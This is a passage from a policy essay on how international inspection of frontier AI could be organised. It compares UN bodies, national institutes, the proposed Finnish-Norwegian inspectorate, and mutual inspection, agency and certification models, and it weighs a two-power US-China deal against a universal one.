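Neutral countries could house the trusted computers on which inspectors repeat a sample of declared work. But a host country's neutrality would not guarantee that nobody had tampered with the computers. For decades the Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, partly because it was Swiss. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged its machines. The United States and China would therefore want to take the equipment apart to check it, wherever it was housed.

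Smaller states can also develop inspection methods before anyone agrees to use them. In 1976, on Sweden's initiative, governments set up a group of scientists from both sides of the Cold War to study how earthquake sensors could detect nuclear tests. The group ran worldwide trials, and its work became the basis of the monitoring system in the 1996 test-ban treaty. A few governments could now study and test power meters and network gateways in the same way, at little cost and without permission from either great power.

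### What the existing bodies can do

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). More bodies now deal with AI, too.

| Body | Members | Can it inspect? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | No | Voted against appointing it | Voted for |
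| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | No | Opposes UN governance of AI | Supports a UN role |
| Security Council | 15 states, five with a veto | It could order inspections but has not done so for AI | Has a veto | Has a veto |
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | No | Signed in 2023 and 2026, refused in 2025 | Signed in 2023, 2025 and 2026 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | No | Member | Not a member |
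| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | No announced power to do so | Not a member | Founder and host |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence for governments. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and will publish its first full assessment in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. It can work faster on a narrow subject. Its first short brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face, came out on 21 September, about ten weeks after the break-in. But the panel relies on what companies publish or choose to share. Its preliminary report found that many developing countries depend on AI they cannot "build, inspect, audit or adapt", in the words of WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026).

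The panel's mandate is "strictly scientific" and "non-political". McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, objects that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is already political. This is true, and it would matter more if a treaty used the panel's findings to set limits, because a dispute over whether a model had exceeded one would become a dispute about the panel's members.

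The Global Dialogue is where governments discuss what to do. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, concluded that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. The next meeting is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also seek "common understandings" on priorities before a UN review in September 2027. Even if they succeed, they will produce a list of subjects rather than rules.

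#### The Security Council

The Security Council has the strongest legal powers. In 1991 it ordered Iraq to admit weapons inspectors, and it could in principle give a similar order about AI. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such an order, so the Council could not impose inspections on the United States or China, the two countries that matter most.

France convened a Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke, as did Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for verification systems that would let states check one another's commitments. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Bengio wanted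 a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. The US-China incident channel still lacks such a definition, so a UN definition could save the two governments some work.

dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reported that the American representative, Michael Kratsios, said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked powers that seek "digital hegemony" and said AI should not become a game for rich countries. He called for stronger regulation and cooperation across borders, but neither requires China to open a data centre to inspectors, so Beijing has not had to show whether it would accept outside control. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any dialogue to work by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report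 on the session. Washington and Moscow therefore both reject outside control.

#### Summits, institutes and Shanghai

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park have no permanent staff and produce only declarations. They have also become less focused on safety. The 2026 summit in New Delhi dealt mainly with spreading AI's benefits, which may be why both great powers could sign its text.

National institutes have more expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI test leading models before release, with the companies' agreement. They belong to a network that also includes Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. Its members compare methods and have run joint tests, but the network has no right to enter a company. China's absence is a loss, because test methods agreed with China would be useful to any later treaty.

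The EU comes closest to having an inspector. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models sold in Europe, including their source code, and to fine companies that refuse. These powers apply to American and Chinese developers, but they don't cover military AI or models that a company uses only inside its own laboratories outside the EU.

China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). None of these aims implies inspections, and the organization couldn't verify a deal between the United States and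 China because the United States is not a member.

### The call for a new institution

Finland and Norway have proposed something closer to an inspectorate. On 21 September 2026 their leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. By its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. The leaders ask UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

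The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text isn't binding and specifies no thresholds. According to the Greek site Enikos, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but told Politico that he would leave open whether it belongs to the UN so that nobody rejects the idea for that reason alone.

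Britain prefers the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Its foreign secretary told the Security Council that Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so it is a reasonable place to agree on tests, but it has no inspectors or permanent secretariat.

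Some governments are avoiding a choice between camps. Kazakhstan endorsed the Finnish-Norwegian text and also helped to found China's organisation.

### Three ways to organise inspections

Under mutual inspection, American and Chinese officials would check each other's data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union once checked each other's missile bases. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is close to this model. It lets both powers verify compliance for themselves, but adds a shared technical body.

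An international agency would instead send its own staff to every member's data centres and report to a board of governments.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a third model in 2023, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies or AI systems, by checking whether they had adopted and enforced the agreed standards. Members would refuse to import goods whose production involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. The proposal does not cover military AI.

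Aviation already works somewhat like this. In May 2021 the United States decided that Mexico's aviation regulator no longer met international standards, a judgment that did not require American officials to inspect every Mexican aircraft. Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States until September 2023, after Mexico had changed its law.

| | Mutual inspection | International agency | Certification |
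|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months, once the two agree | Years | Years |
| Expertise | High | Hard to recruit | Needs fewer specialists |
| Neutrality | Low | Highest | Depends on who sets the standards |
| Resistance to a veto | Low | High for findings, low for penalties | High against small states, low against great powers |

Speed is a strong argument for mutual inspection, given how quickly AI improves. US and Soviet inspectors started work under the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles in July 1988, seven months after its signature. The chemical weapons inspectorate began inspections more than four years after governments signed its convention, because dozens of states had to ratify it first. Certification might be slower still. The Financial Action Task Force, which judges countries' rules against money laundering, was founded in 1989 but did not publish its first blacklist until 2000.

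Staffing would be the agency's largest practical problem. Two inspectors spending three days a month at a data centre would use 72 working days a year. If each inspector spent 100 days a year in the field, the agency would need about 240 to 950 inspectors to cover the world's estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. The IAEA has roughly 300 for the world's nuclear industry. Few people understand large AI clusters, and AI companies pay them far more than the UN does. The two powers could lend staff, but that would make the agency somewhat less neutral.

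Other governments would still find an agency's findings easier to believe than an American accusation against China or a Chinese one against the United States. An agency could also keep what its inspectors saw from the inspected country's rival, which mutual inspection can't do. Certification would be less neutral in practice if Washington and Brussels wrote most of the standards, and Beijing could dismiss it as export controls under another name.

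#### Who could block a finding

Under mutual inspection, either side can refuse to admit inspectors. The other side then knows that something is wrong but has no independent body to confirm it. The IAEA's 35-member board, by contrast, decides by majority, so no single state can stop it from finding a violation. Penalties, however, usually depend on the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto them.

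The IAEA is also a weaker precedent than Stubb's preference suggests. It has a right to inspect states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, but the United States and China let it check only civilian facilities that they have offered. An AI agency would mostly have to inspect those two countries. The chemical weapons inspectorate would be the better model, because it inspects American and Chinese factories under the same rules as everyone else's.

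Certification seems hard to veto because each country controls its own imports, but it works only when the uncertified country depends on access to a market more than importers there depend on its products. The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist the country, despite repeated Ukrainian requests, because several large members opposed it. Germany is even less likely to ban every product made with American AI. A certificate also describes a country's laws and regulators, so a government with excellent laws could be certified while running a secret project.

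Different models would probably suit different countries. The two powers could inspect each other, since neither is likely to rely wholly on anyone else, and an agency could check large data centres in places such as Malaysia and the Gulf. Certification would work for countries with little computing power, where the main danger is a careless regulator. Brazil and Argentina have combined two of these models since 1991. Each country sends inspectors to the other's nuclear plants through a joint agency, and the IAEA checks both.

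### Two powers first, or everyone

A two-power deal could come sooner because fewer governments have to agree. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere in less than two weeks, after years of fruitless talks in larger groups. More than 100 countries then joined, but France and China refused and later tested in the atmosphere.

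The refusals could matter more for AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would last until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years. They expect nearly every other state to join if the two countries lead, with sanctions for some of those that hesitate.

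Smaller states have reason to dislike that plan. Pakistan supported slowing the most advanced AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). A country with few chips would lose its chance to catch up, while the two leaders kept the models they already had. India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

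In Shenzhen, the United States, China and Russia demanded that international courts respect officials' immunity, which gave other states one more reason to worry. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," Jonathan Eyal of the British think tank RUSI said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026). He was talking about courts, but governments that distrust the three powers on law are unlikely to trust two of them to police their computers.

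Including all countries from the start would give more of them a say in the terms. Türkiye, for example, wants a UN convention on AI. But Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, objects that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He would rather the EU and the United States enforce existing laws, with large fines or prison for executives. The autonomous weapons talks support his point about speed. A universal process that works by consensus would also let Washington block an agreement without saying what it would accept instead.

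It would probably be better to begin with the United States and China and write the agreement so that others can join on known terms. The two powers could publish the limits, promise members access to permitted AI services, and let technicians from other countries observe some inspections from the start. Without such terms, they would be asking host countries to admit inspectors whose findings those countries might never see. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates could reasonably refuse until promised a copy of the results and a vote on the rules.
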